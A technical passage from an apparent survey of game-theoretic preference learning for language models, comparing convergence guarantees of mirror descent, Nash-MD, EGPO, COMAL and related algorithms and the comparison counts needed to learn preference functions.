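The middle term accounts for the regret caused by wrong forecasts. In self-play, the win rates change only because the policy does, and no response's win rate can change by more than the total change in the policy's probabilities. If η is at most 1/2, the last term therefore cancels the middle one in every round after the first. The regret then stays below a fixed bound however long training continues, so the exploitability of the mixture falls as 1/T.

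Zhang and colleagues state a duality gap of at most 4√D/T, using a step size of 1/2 or √D, whichever is smaller. But D is at least ln N, so with two or more responses the step size is always 1/2. The regret bound then gives R ≤ 2D + 1/2 and a duality gap of at most (4D + 1)/T, which still shrinks as 1/T but grows with D instead of √D. The difference is large for text. In the 100-token example, the stated bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.05 after about 1,400 updates, and the corrected bound guarantees it after about 46,000. The corrected number is still five times smaller than with plain mirror descent, and at an exploitability of 0.01 it is 25 times smaller.

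The same constant appears in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), which applies a two-step update of this kind to a much smaller game. For each prompt, the method samples N responses from the reference policy and solves the game among only those responses. It needs (2 ln N + 1/2)/δ updates to reach a target accuracy δ. With 64 samples and δ = 0.05, this means 177 updates of a 64-entry table, so exact updates are practical. The method also needs on the order of N² comparisons per prompt. Its result holds against other responses only to the extent that the sample represents them.

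The basic regret argument also extends to the KL-regularised game. Because the divergence is convex, a mixture's penalty is no larger than the average penalty of its members, so the mixture's exploitability is still at most R/T. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) gives such a bound for plain mirror descent. However, the payoffs now include logarithms of probability ratios, which can be very large. According to Zhang and colleagues, that paper's regret bound assumes a limit on these ratios and grows in proportion to it. They also found that the cancellation behind the 1/T rate fails in the regularised game, because the logarithms can change much more than the policy's probabilities.

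They conclude that the game doesn't need an explicit penalty, because each update already keeps the new policy close to the old one. That argument is weak for long training runs, because limiting each step doesn't limit the total distance. An algorithm that approaches the unregularised equilibrium will move far from the reference policy whenever the equilibrium is far from that policy.

### Mixtures of policies and averages of weights

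All these guarantees apply to the mixture π̄. During training, the learner plays only against its current policy, so it doesn't need the mixture. Munos and colleagues note that fictitious play, an older method, trains against the mixture of all past policies. Deploying the mixture, however, requires storing every policy. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 46,000 copies would take roughly 740 terabytes.

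Zhang and colleagues point out that language-model training often uses only about three rounds, so a developer could deploy the mixture directly. After three rounds, however, the bounds guarantee nothing, because they are above 0.5, the highest value exploitability can take. Even against the rival that picks the best of 100 reference samples, the bound is 0.88 for plain mirror descent and over 3 for the optimistic version. Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm also outputs the final policy, not the mixture. Similarly, SPO's theoretical algorithm returns the mixture, but its practical version returns whichever single policy does best on validation data. In a cyclic game, all of these single policies may be easy to beat.

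Running the stored models together and averaging their next-token probabilities doesn't reproduce the mixture either. Suppose one policy always answers "New York" and another always answers "Los Angeles". The mixture gives each answer half the time. Averaging the predictions at every token still gives the first policy half the weight after "Los", so the output may be "Los York". The correct method weights each model by the probability it gave to the text so far, which requires running every stored model on every token.

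Averaging the networks' weights would give a single model, but its policy would generally differ from the average of the policies. Take a policy with one parameter θ that chooses response a with probability σ(θ). This probability is 50% at θ = 0 and 98% at θ = 4, so an even mixture of the two policies chooses a 74% of the time. The averaged parameter, θ = 2, gives 88%. With more than one layer, the result can be much worse. A network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ computes the same function when both weights are 1 as when both are −1, but averaging the weights makes them zero, so the output is always zero. Weight averaging comes close to the mixture when the networks are so similar that their outputs change almost linearly between them. None of these theorems bounds the error for networks that are less similar.

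A developer could instead train one new network to imitate responses sampled from the mixture. If the new network assigns every set of responses a probability within δ of the mixture's, its exploitability is at most δ higher than the mixture's. This removes the need to store the mixture's policies after training, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the network imitates the mixture.

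## Proofs that the final policy reaches equilibrium

If the equilibrium policy gives every response a positive probability, self-play by mirror descent never moves the policy closer to equilibrium and usually moves it further away, even though the average of all the policies approaches equilibrium. Most proofs that the final policy reaches equilibrium are therefore for modified algorithms, which pull the policy towards a reference policy or look one step ahead.

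### Why plain self-play circles

In the two-to-one cycle, where y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, the equilibrium policy π* is uniform. Suppose the current policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their win rates against it are

- y₁: 1/2 + (0.2 − 0.3)/6 = 0.4833
- y₂: 1/2 + (0.5 − 0.2)/6 = 0.5500
- y₃: 1/2 + (0.3 − 0.5)/6 = 0.4667

An update with η = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.4915, 0.3152 and 0.1933. The distance from equilibrium is

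KL(π*, π) = −ln 3 − (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃)/3

It rises from 0.0702 to 0.0708.

A smaller step doesn't help. For the rival π*, the identity behind the regret bound becomes

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η P(π* ≻ πₜ)

The uniform policy has a win rate of 1/2 against every opponent in this game, so the last term is η/2. The win rates average 1/2 under πₜ, so log Zₜ is at least η/2 by Jensen's inequality. The divergence therefore can't fall. The same argument applies to every game with an equilibrium that gives each response positive probability, because such an equilibrium also has a win rate of 1/2 against every opponent.

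Near the centre of the cycle, the policy completes a lap in about 65 rounds at η = 1, and the divergence doubles about every 75 rounds. At η = 0.1, a lap takes about 650 rounds and a doubling about 7,500. Smaller steps slow the outward drift more than the circling, but they never reverse the drift.

SPPO, which approximates this update, diverges in the last iterate on cycles like this one, but *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) states this too generally. Suppose one response beats every other with a win rate of at least 1/2 + m, and the step size is below 2m. The identity above then shows that the response's probability rises in every round, so plain self-play converges to always giving it. Convergence of the final policy is a problem only when the equilibrium has to mix responses.

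### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, moves the policy towards the reference policy before each mirror-descent step. It first forms a geometric mixture of the two, which averages their log-probabilities:

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

It then updates from this mixture, using win rates against the mixture:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̃ₜ))

With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and η = 1, the update again starts from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising each probability to the power 0.9 and rescaling gives a mixture of 0.4831, 0.3051 and 0.2118, with a divergence of 0.0570. The win rates against this mixture are 0.4845, 0.5452 and 0.4703, so the new policy is 0.4755, 0.3190 and 0.2055, with a divergence of 0.0575. Mixing in the reference policy therefore reduces the divergence by 0.0133, and the win-rate step increases it by only 0.0005.

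The example flatters the method because the reference policy is itself the equilibrium. In general, Nash-MD approaches the regularised equilibrium, which can differ from both the reference policy and the original equilibrium. Writing π*_β for the regularised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π*_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β, πₜ) + 2η²

The proof has three steps:

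- Mixing: KL(π*_β, π̃ₜ) is at most (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β, πₜ) + ηβ [KL(π*_β, π_ref) − KL(π̃ₜ, π_ref)].
- Updating: the mirror-descent step adds at most η [1/2 − P(π*_β ≻ π̃ₜ)] + 2η².
- Combining: the two bracketed terms add up to η [1/2 − P_β(π*_β ≻ π̃ₜ)], where P_β is the regularised payoff. This can't be positive, because the regularised equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against every opponent.

The learner plays against the mixture π̃ₜ because of the third step. The mixing step produces a penalty term for π̃ₜ, which combines with the win rate to form the regularised payoff only if the win rate is also measured against π̃ₜ.

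With step sizes ηₜ = 2/(β(t + 2)), the inequality gives

KL(π*_β, π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1))

The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on the starting policy. The starting policy has no effect because ηβ = 1 at the first step, which makes the mixture equal to the reference policy.

The number of updates needed to guarantee a given divergence grows as 1/β². With β = 0.01, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 800,000 exact updates. Even then, by Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' win rates against the same opponent can differ by up to √(0.1/2), or about 22 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 points requires a divergence of at most 0.005, which takes about 16 million updates.

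The published constant is larger than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to the win-rate step replaces 2η² with η²/8, which divides the final bound by 16. The two update counts fall to about 50,000 and 1 million, but the dependence on β stays the same.

Nash-MD needs shrinking step sizes to reach the regularised equilibrium. With a fixed step size, it can only settle at a policy that is the regularised best reply to that policy's own mixture with the reference, which isn't the regularised equilibrium unless the mixture and the policy coincide. The one-step inequality accordingly guarantees linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, only down to a floor of 2η/β. This explains why *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Nash-MD's convergence as linear although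 Nash-MD's theorem gives a 1/T rate.

### Mirror descent on the regularised game

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game starts from the same mixture but plays against the current policy:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

In the example, it lowers the divergence to 0.0577, almost as far as Nash-MD does. It stops moving only at the regularised equilibrium, whatever the step size, so the step size doesn't have to shrink to remove a bias.

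*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this update in MTPO, an algorithm for multi-turn conversations, and proves that its final policy converges. Munos and colleagues note that the speed of convergence depends on the inverse of the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy. If the reference policy can give every 100-token response, this inverse is at least 10^500. A bound proportional to it would be useless, but one that depended only on its logarithm would be far less affected.

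This dependence isn't inherent in the update. The penalty enters through the log-ratio log(πₜ(y)/π_ref(y)), which could be very large for a rare response. But if training starts at the reference policy, ηβ is at most 1 and updates are exact, the log-ratio stays between −1/β and 1/β, because each update multiplies the existing log-ratios by 1 − ηβ, then adds at most η to the spread between them.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove a linear rate with no smallest-probability term. For any step size up to β/(β² + 1/2),

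KL(π*_β, π after T updates) ≤ (1 − ηβ/2)^T KL(π*_β, π_ref)

The initial divergence is at most 1/(2β), because the regularised equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against the reference policy and its win rate can't exceed 1. With β = 0.01, the initial divergence is at most 50, and the bound falls to 0.1 after about 62,000 updates and to 0.001 after about 108,000. The published Nash-MD bound takes 80 million updates to reach 0.001. These figures hold for any number of responses.

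Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, start from magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and coauthors introduced in 2022. It penalises distance both from the current policy and from a fixed "magnet", here the reference policy. With exact updates, this is the same algorithm under another name: their step size η corresponds to η/(1 + ηβ) in the update above. The guarantee is

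KL(π*_β, π after T updates) ≤ (1 + ηβ)^(−T) KL(π*_β, π_ref)

for η up to β/L², where L limits how much any response's win rate changes per unit of total change in the policy's probabilities. In the preference game, L is at most 1/2, so η can be 4β. At β = 0.01, the bound then reaches 0.1 after about 16,000 updates, a quarter of the previous figure. All of these linear rates still slow down as 1/β², because the largest step size they allow is itself proportional to β.

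### Preferences that are close to a difference of scores

Koriyama and Liang show that the rate can be much better when a single score nearly explains the preferences. Let s be the smallest error with which any scores f can reproduce all the margins, so that P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 is always within s of f(y) − f(y'). Their algorithm computes the opponent's regularised best reply to the current policy, then moves the policy against that reply:

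- νₜ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₜ)/β)
- πₜ₊₁ maximises P(π ≻ νₜ) − β KL(π, π_ref) − (β/η) KL(π, πₜ)

If η = β²/s², the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + β²/s² per round. Since s is at most 1/2, this factor is at least 1 + 4β², the factor from magnetic mirror descent.

In the two-to-one cycle, scores don't help predict the win rates, and s is 1/6. At β = 0.01, cutting the divergence by a factor of 500 takes about 1,700 rounds. For three responses that follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0, 1/2 and 1, win rates aren't exactly linear in the score differences, but s is only 0.0046. Because this is smaller than β, a second theorem applies, in which the policy moves straight to its regularised best reply to νₜ. This theorem bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set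 of responses. Each round multiplies the bound by (s/β)², or 0.21, so five rounds reduce it more than a thousandfold.

Transitive preferences alone don't ensure this speed. If the Bradley–Terry scores are 0, 3 and 6, s rises to about 0.136, close to its value in the cycle, because win rates flatten as they approach 1. A language model can produce both excellent and nonsensical responses, so some pairs probably have large score differences, and s depends on the worst pair.

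The step size must also depend on s. Koriyama and Liang bound s with an explicit formula based on the largest inconsistency around any three responses, but the formula still involves every triple. They also believe that fast convergence under general preferences requires the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty has a practical drawback because it requires sampling from a geometric mixture of two policies.

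### Reaching the original equilibrium

A linear rate on the regularised game also gives a guarantee for the original game if β is small enough. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over N responses. Any opponent's divergence from it is at most ln N, so the regularised equilibrium's exploitability is at most β ln N. Choosing β = ε/(2 ln N) limits this to ε/2, and further updates can bring the distance from the regularised equilibrium below ε/2.

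For 1,000 responses and an exploitability of 0.05, the theorem of Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues requires about 660,000 updates, while the earlier bound for the average policy requires about 1,400. For 100-token responses, the figures are about 29 billion and 230,000. Removing the need to store old policies therefore greatly increases the number of updates these guarantees require, though this doesn't establish an equally large difference in actual training.

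The number of updates in this argument grows roughly as (ln N)²/ε², which may explain why published comparisons disagree about magnetic preference optimization. Chen and colleagues list a rate of about 1/ε² on the original game, while Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, list only eventual convergence. The 1/ε² rate comes from using a small fixed penalty, whereas the method's main theorem for the original game gives no rate.

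That theorem keeps β fixed and moves the reference policy. The learner solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. COMAL uses the same outer loop, an instance of the proximal-point method, which also underlies some proofs for parameterised policies. Each exact solution satisfies

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₖ₊₁)/β)

This looks like a mirror-descent step of size 1/β, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. The difference is enough to reverse the drift. For any equilibrium π* of the original game at a finite divergence from πₖ,

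KL(π*, πₖ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*, πₖ) − KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ)

Each change of reference policy therefore reduces the policy's divergence from equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new and old policies. In the three-response cycle with β = 0.1, each exact solution roughly halves the divergence from equilibrium once the policy is near the centre. Finding each solution takes a long calculation, because the linear rate above guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the inner error only after about 700 updates.

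Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the sequence of policies converges to an equilibrium if each regularised game can be solved exactly and some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the initial policy. A language model normally gives every response some probability, so the second condition excludes games with a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others. This condition seems stronger than necessary, because the calculation in the proof also shows that a Condorcet winner's probability rises at every change of reference policy until it reaches 1.

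Wang, Ma and colleagues prove convergence from any reference policy that gives every response some probability, and extend the analysis to approximate inner solutions. They advertise both a linear rate and convergence to the original equilibrium, but the linear rate applies only while the reference policy is fixed, and the main theorem doesn't bound how many times that policy must change.

### Extragradient steps

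An extragradient method gets a similar benefit without solving a whole regularised game. It takes a provisional step, measures the win rates against the resulting policy, then goes back and repeats the step with those win rates. EGPO adds the usual pull towards the reference policy:

- πₜ₊½(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))
- πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ₊½))

The look-ahead stops the outward drift in the cycle even when β = 0. A plain step from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with η = 1 gives a provisional policy of 0.4915, 0.3152 and 0.1933, as before. Repeating the step from the original policy, but with win rates against the provisional one, lowers the divergence from 0.0702 to 0.0697, whereas the plain step raised it to 0.0708.

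Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. The step size no longer has to shrink with β, which could make the method much faster when β is small. However, their theorem requires

η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1)

For three responses and β = 0.01, the step size η can be 0.14, and a 500-fold reduction takes about 4,400 updates. The guarantee is better than that of Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues only when there are fewer than about 50 responses. With 10^500 responses, the permitted step size is too small for the theorem to be useful. This restriction may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, since the 1/T proof for optimistic mirror descent allows a step size of 1/2 for any number of responses.

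The same restriction affects the result for the original game. Starting from a uniform reference policy with β = ε/(4 ln N), EGPO's final policy reaches a duality gap of ε after a number of updates that Zhou and colleagues write as Õ(1/ε), omitting logarithmic factors. The full expression is proportional to 1/(ηε), and 1/η is at least 2N + 1, so the number of updates grows as N/ε.

For 1,000 responses and an exploitability of 0.05, the constants in EGPO's theorem imply about 14 million updates, about 20 times the figure for plain mirror descent with a small β. EGPO's bound is better only for exploitabilities below roughly 0.003. The small-β argument also gives regularised mirror descent a finite-time guarantee for the original game, although Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO's guarantee as unique among these algorithms.

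EGPO's theorem does cover noisy win rates. If each estimate has an independent error that averages zero and has variance parameter σ², the expected divergence still falls at the same rate, down to a floor of

4σ² ln(3N)/β

If a developer estimates each win rate from M comparisons, σ² is at most 1/(4M). With 1,000 responses and β = 0.01, a floor of 0.1 requires about 8,000 comparisons per response. EGPO measures win rates twice per update, so each update would need about 16 million comparisons. The floor doesn't fall with the step size. However, smaller steps should average out more of the noise, so the true requirement may be lower.

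### Optimistic updates without a penalty

The exact form of ONPO's two-step update is optimistic multiplicative weights. It doesn't need an extra round of comparisons for a provisional policy. Its final policy, and not just its average policy, can converge to equilibrium in the original game, with no penalty or reference policy.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved this in 2018 for games with a unique equilibrium, but without a rate. Wei and coauthors added a linear rate in 2020 under the same assumption. Chen and colleagues replace uniqueness with the condition that some equilibrium uses every response. They require η to be less than 1/(2L'), where L' is the largest margin between any two responses. The guarantee starts after a burn-in period, during which the policy may still oscillate:

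KL(π*, πₜ) ≤ p_min exp(−c(t − T₀)) for t ≥ T₀

Here p_min is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches, T₀ is the burn-in length, and c is proportional to η² p_min³ C². The constant C measures how large the win-rate differences are for a policy at a given distance from equilibrium. If a policy far from equilibrium nearly ties with every response, C is small and the learner gets little information about which way to move.

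Chen and colleagues mainly improve these constants. The burn-in bound of Wei and coauthors contains the factor N^(4/p_min), which is 10^40 for ten equally likely responses. The new bound replaces this with N²/p_min⁶, which is 10^8 in the same case. The improvement comes from analysing how a response with a tiny probability recovers. Its probability grows exponentially once it starts winning, so the policy doesn't stay near the edge for long.

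The new bound is still enormous when there are many responses. Since p_min can't exceed 1/N, the factor N²/p_min⁶ is at least N⁸, or 10^24 for 1,000 responses. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because no linear rate for this algorithm can hold with the same constants in every game. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cai and coauthors that, for a broad class of algorithms including this one, last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in zero-sum games with two actions.

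The full-support condition is a more basic obstacle for language models. An equilibrium assigns no probability to responses outside the Smith set, so the condition fails if judges consistently prefer sensible answers to random characters. It also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The theorem could still apply to a game restricted to a few good responses that form a cycle, but a developer would first have to find those responses.

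### The tabular guarantees compared

In the table, T is the number of updates, N is the number of responses, and ε is the target duality gap. A rate written as a power of T multiplies the initial divergence from the regularised equilibrium.

| Algorithm | Game solved | Guarantee for the final policy | Main conditions | Feedback assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Divergence at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Step size 2/(β(t + 2)) | Exact win rates |
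| MTPO | Regularised | Converges; speed depends on the reference policy's smallest probability | Positive β | Exact payoffs |
| Mirror descent, as analysed in COMAL | Regularised | (1 − ηβ/2)^T | η ≤ β/(β² + 1/2) | Exact win rates |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Regularised | (1 + ηβ)^(−T) | η ≤ β/L² | Exact win rates |
| Best-reply method of Koriyama and Liang | Regularised | (1 + β²/s²)^(−T) | Step size set using s | Exact win rates |
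| EGPO | Regularised | (1 − ηβ)^T, plus a floor if there is noise | η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1) | Exact, or independent errors averaging zero |
| EGPO with small β | Original | Gap of ε after about N/ε updates, ignoring logarithms | Uniform reference policy | Exact win rates |
| COMAL | Original | Converges, no rate | An equilibrium with the initial policy's support; exact inner solutions | Exact win rates |
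| Magnetic preference optimization | Original | Converges, no rate | Reference policy moves after each inner solution | Exact win rates |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Linear after a burn-in | An equilibrium that uses every response | Exact win rates |

For text, a bound that is polynomial in N is exponential in the length of a response, because each extra token multiplies N by the size of the vocabulary. The bounds for EGPO and optimistic multiplicative weights, including its improved version, have this problem. Wei and coauthors' bound is worse because it is exponential in 1/p_min, and therefore at least exponential in N. The bounds for Nash-MD, magnetic mirror descent and COMAL's inner solver avoid this problem by fixing β, but with β fixed, the target policy may lose to opponents far from the reference policy.

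These three bounds assume that the learner knows every response's win rate exactly. EGPO's theorem allows errors, but they must be independent and average to zero, so it doesn't cover a preference model with a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers. Learning from one observed comparison at a time requires separate proofs, which give slower convergence rates.

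## Guarantees when the preference function must be learned from comparisons

A learner that has only individual judgements instead of exact win rates must both estimate the preference function and solve the game, and each task adds error.

Suppose a fitted preference function P̂ is within δ of the true function P for every pair of responses, and a solver finds a policy π̂ whose exploitability in the fitted game is at most s. For any opponent π',

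P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − δ ≥ 1/2 − s − δ

The true exploitability is therefore at most s + δ. More updates reduce s, but only more or better comparisons reduce δ.

Estimating each pair's win rate separately takes many comparisons. A set of 1,000 responses contains 499,500 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,400 comparisons per pair are enough to estimate every win rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, or 1.7 billion comparisons for one prompt. Better methods need fewer, but they still require comparisons involving every response. Most results for large problems therefore assume that the preference function belongs to a known class, so that comparing one pair also gives information about others.

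### Optimism, pessimism and coverage

A learned preference function can fit the data well and still be wrong about pairs that rarely appear in it. How to deal with such pairs depends on whether the learner can collect more comparisons.

The usual approach with a fixed dataset is pessimism. The learner keeps every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and evaluates each policy with the function least favourable to it. A response that looks strong only because the data contain few comparisons with it therefore scores low. The guarantee still depends on coverage, because pessimism can't identify a good response if the data contain no information about it.

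A learner that can collect new comparisons can use optimism, which means evaluating each policy with the most favourable preference function that fits the comparisons so far. A policy that scores well this way is good if the estimate is correct. Otherwise, comparing its responses with those of a strong opponent tends to reveal the error, so the learner can rule that function out.

The eluder dimension limits how often such errors can occur. For a given accuracy ε, it is the length of the longest list of response pairs in which, for each new pair, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on the new one. More exactly, for some ε' ≥ ε, their squared differences on the earlier pairs sum to at most ε'², while their difference on the new pair is at least ε'. Wang and colleagues describe the eluder dimension as the number of worst-case mistakes a learner must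 make to identify an unknown function. If every pair's win rate can vary freely, the dimension grows with the number of pairs. For linear functions of d features, it is about d, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of responses.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

Wang and colleagues study tasks with many steps, in which judges compare whole sequences of states and actions. The learner may not know how its actions change the state. They build a Markov game, a game played over a series of states, from two independent copies of the task. Each player acts in one copy, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers the first player's sequence. Neither player may see the other's copy, because otherwise a player could react to the opponent's moves, which no policy for the original task can do. The equilibria of this restricted game are exactly the equilibrium policies of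 the original preference game.

If judges look only at the final state, such as whether a kitchen ends up clean, each player can run an existing low-regret algorithm with a reward of 1 for winning the comparison and 0 for losing it. With S states, A actions and H steps, reaching a duality gap of ε takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For problems with a linear structure in d features, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128. Both versions run efficiently, but the first is impractical for text because every possible beginning of a response is a separate state.

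When judgements depend on the whole sequence, Wang and colleagues adapt an algorithm called optimistic maximum likelihood. In each round the learner

- keeps every combination of preference function and environment model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one;
- finds the policy with the highest worst-case win rate under any combination it has kept;
- finds the opponent with the lowest losing rate against that policy, again under any combination it has kept;
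- plays both policies, asks a judge to compare the results, and adds the answer to the data.

The output is the uniform mixture of the policies from the second step.

The proof relies on the true preference function staying in the set with high probability. The optimistic worst-case win rate is then at least the true value of the game, 1/2, and the third step gives a lower bound on the policy's true worst-case win rate. The policy's exploitability is at most the difference between these two values. If the difference is large, two functions in the set give very different predictions for the policies the judge is about to compare, so the comparison is informative. The eluder dimension limits how many times the difference can be large.

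To reach a duality gap of ε, the algorithm needs a number of samples on the order of

d_P |Π_exp| ln|𝒫| / ε² + d_M ln|ℳ| / ε²

The first term comes from learning how the environment behaves. It depends on the number of candidate models |𝒫|, their complexity d_P, and the number of exploration policies per round. The second term comes from learning the preferences. It depends on the number of candidate preference functions |ℳ| and their eluder dimension d_M. A language model's environment only appends each new token to the text. This rule is known in advance, so only the second term remains.

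This guarantee covers data but not computation. The second and third steps search jointly over all policies and all the functions in the set. Even with a finite list of candidates, the obvious procedure solves a separate game for each candidate in every round. For a neural network, the set would contain every setting of the weights that fits the data well, and no known method searches it both exactly and efficiently. The output mixture also requires storing one policy per round.

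### Offline and online learning of the regularised game

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of analysis to the KL-regularised game in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Their payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the win rate, so the guarantees also cover standard RLHF with the same penalty if the Bradley–Terry model holds. They assume that the true payoff function belongs to a finite class ℛ and that the log-odds lie between −B and B.

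For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, they fit the function by maximum likelihood and build a set of functions close to the fitted one on the data. The learner then solves the game with the least favourable function in the set. If the policies' coverage coefficient is at most C, their theorem bounds the duality gap, with probability at least 1 − p, by

8 √(2C ln(2|ℛ|/p) / (γ²n))

The coverage coefficient C measures how much two functions can differ on the relevant policies, relative to how much they differ on the data. The constant γ is roughly e^(−B)/2 when B is large.

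The required number of comparisons grows steeply with B. Suppose there are a million candidate functions, 95% confidence, C = 1 and a target gap of 0.4 in log-odds, which is about 0.1 in win rate when comparisons are nearly even. The bound then requires about 1.8 million comparisons if no preference is more lopsided than 80 to 20, and about 570 million if preferences can reach 99 to 1. The difference comes from using log-odds, which change greatly between win rates of 99% and 99.9% even though those rates are almost the same.

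Coverage can matter just as much. Suppose the equilibrium policy always gives response b, a rival always gives response a, and the data come from a policy that gives b with probability 1/10 and a with probability 1/1,000. Only one comparison in 5,000 is between a and b. If the class lets their win rate vary independently of every other pair's, the coefficient C is 5,000, and the bound requires 5,000 times as many comparisons as it would with C = 1. A class in which similar responses share features would have a smaller coefficient.

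Earlier work on two-player games assumed that the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. Covering only the equilibrium policy isn't enough, because an opponent missing from the data might beat it. Ye and colleagues weaken this assumption. If the data cover the strongest opponent poorly, their bound can use a better-covered opponent instead, with an added term for the difference between the two.

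They also analyse a simpler form of pessimism, which subtracts a bonus from each estimated payoff according to its uncertainty. The bonus is easier to approximate but gives a looser bound. It also breaks the symmetry of the game. If the learner subtracts the same amount from the payoff of a against b and the payoff of b against a, the two are no longer opposites, so self-play with a single policy doesn't solve the game and the algorithm has to compute two policies.

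When new comparisons are available, the learner adds the bonus instead. A main policy plays the equilibrium of this optimistic game, while a second policy, the "enhancer", looks for the strongest reply to it. Judges compare the two policies' responses in batches. The number of rounds is about twice the eluder coefficient, a close relative of the eluder dimension, and the batch size grows as 1/ε². With the same million functions, an 80–20 limit, an eluder coefficient of 100 and a target exploitability of 0.2 in log-odds, the theorem requires about 200 rounds of 130 million comparisons each. It guarantees that at least one of the 200 policies meets the target, which the learner must then identify with a validation set.

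Both algorithms assume that the learner can fit the best function in the class, compute the largest disagreement between functions that fit, and solve each resulting game exactly. Ye and colleagues do not give procedures for these steps.

Their conclusion about win rates also needs a correction. Even when the KL penalty is negligible, a policy close to equilibrium in log-odds doesn't always win about half the time against every opponent. They argue that it does, but averaging log-odds is different from averaging win rates. Suppose y₂ beats y₁ 99% of the time, y₁ beats y₃ 60% of the time, and y₃ beats y₂ 60% of the time. The log-odds equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of about 7.5%, 7.5% and 85%. Its average log-odds against each response is zero, but it wins only 45% of its comparisons with y₁.

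### Learning without explicit exploration

With a KL penalty, a learner may not need optimism at all. The greedy approach fits a preference function to the data, plays the equilibrium of the fitted game as if the fit were exact, adds the new comparisons and repeats. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, report a 2025 theorem by Wu and coauthors (not the group behind SPPO) that bounds the regret of this approach over T rounds by a multiple of

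e^(9/β) (log T)²

Regret here is the sum of the policies' exploitabilities in the regularised game. Because (log T)² grows slowly, the average exploitability per round falls almost as fast as 1/T.

The KL penalty makes this possible because it keeps each response's probability in the regularised equilibrium at or above e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Every greedy policy therefore keeps sampling every response the reference policy could give, though perhaps rarely. The factor e^(−1/β) is 37% when β = 1, but about one in 22,000 when β = 0.1. The constant in the regret bound grows for the same reason, from about 8,100 at β = 1 to about 10^39 at β = 0.1, so at the smaller penalty the bound is too loose to be informative for any feasible amount of training.

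Lee and colleagues remove the exponential constant by assuming better data. They also give each response a list of d features, φ, with length at most 1, and model preferences as

P(φ ≻ φ') = μ(φᵀΘφ')

The link function μ, such as the logistic function, turns a number into a probability. The unknown d × d matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning transposing it reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the sign of φᵀΘφ', and the two win rates sum to 1.

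Two features are enough to produce a preference cycle. If three responses are spaced equally around the unit circle, and Θ has zeros on the diagonal and 0.8 and −0.8 off it, then under the logistic link each response beats the next about two times in three. The model also includes Bradley–Terry. If φ consists of a score r and the constant 1, and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 1 and −1, then φᵀΘφ' is r − r', after rescaling to keep the features within the length limit.

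### Why the penalty speeds up learning

The central theorem of Lee and colleagues bounds exploitability by the square of the estimation error. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the regularised game with an estimated matrix Θ̂. In the true regularised game, let X be the exploitability of π̂ and π̃ its strongest opponent. Let e be the average squared length of (Θ − Θ̂)φ over the policy's responses, and let L be a bound on the first two derivatives of μ. Finally, let D be the root-mean-square distance between π̂ and π̃ over prompts, where the distance for one prompt is the total absolute difference in their probabilities.

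- **Fitted game:** π̂ scores at least 1/2 against π̃ in the fitted game. The penalties are the same in both games, so X is at most the error in the predicted win rate of π̂ against π̃.
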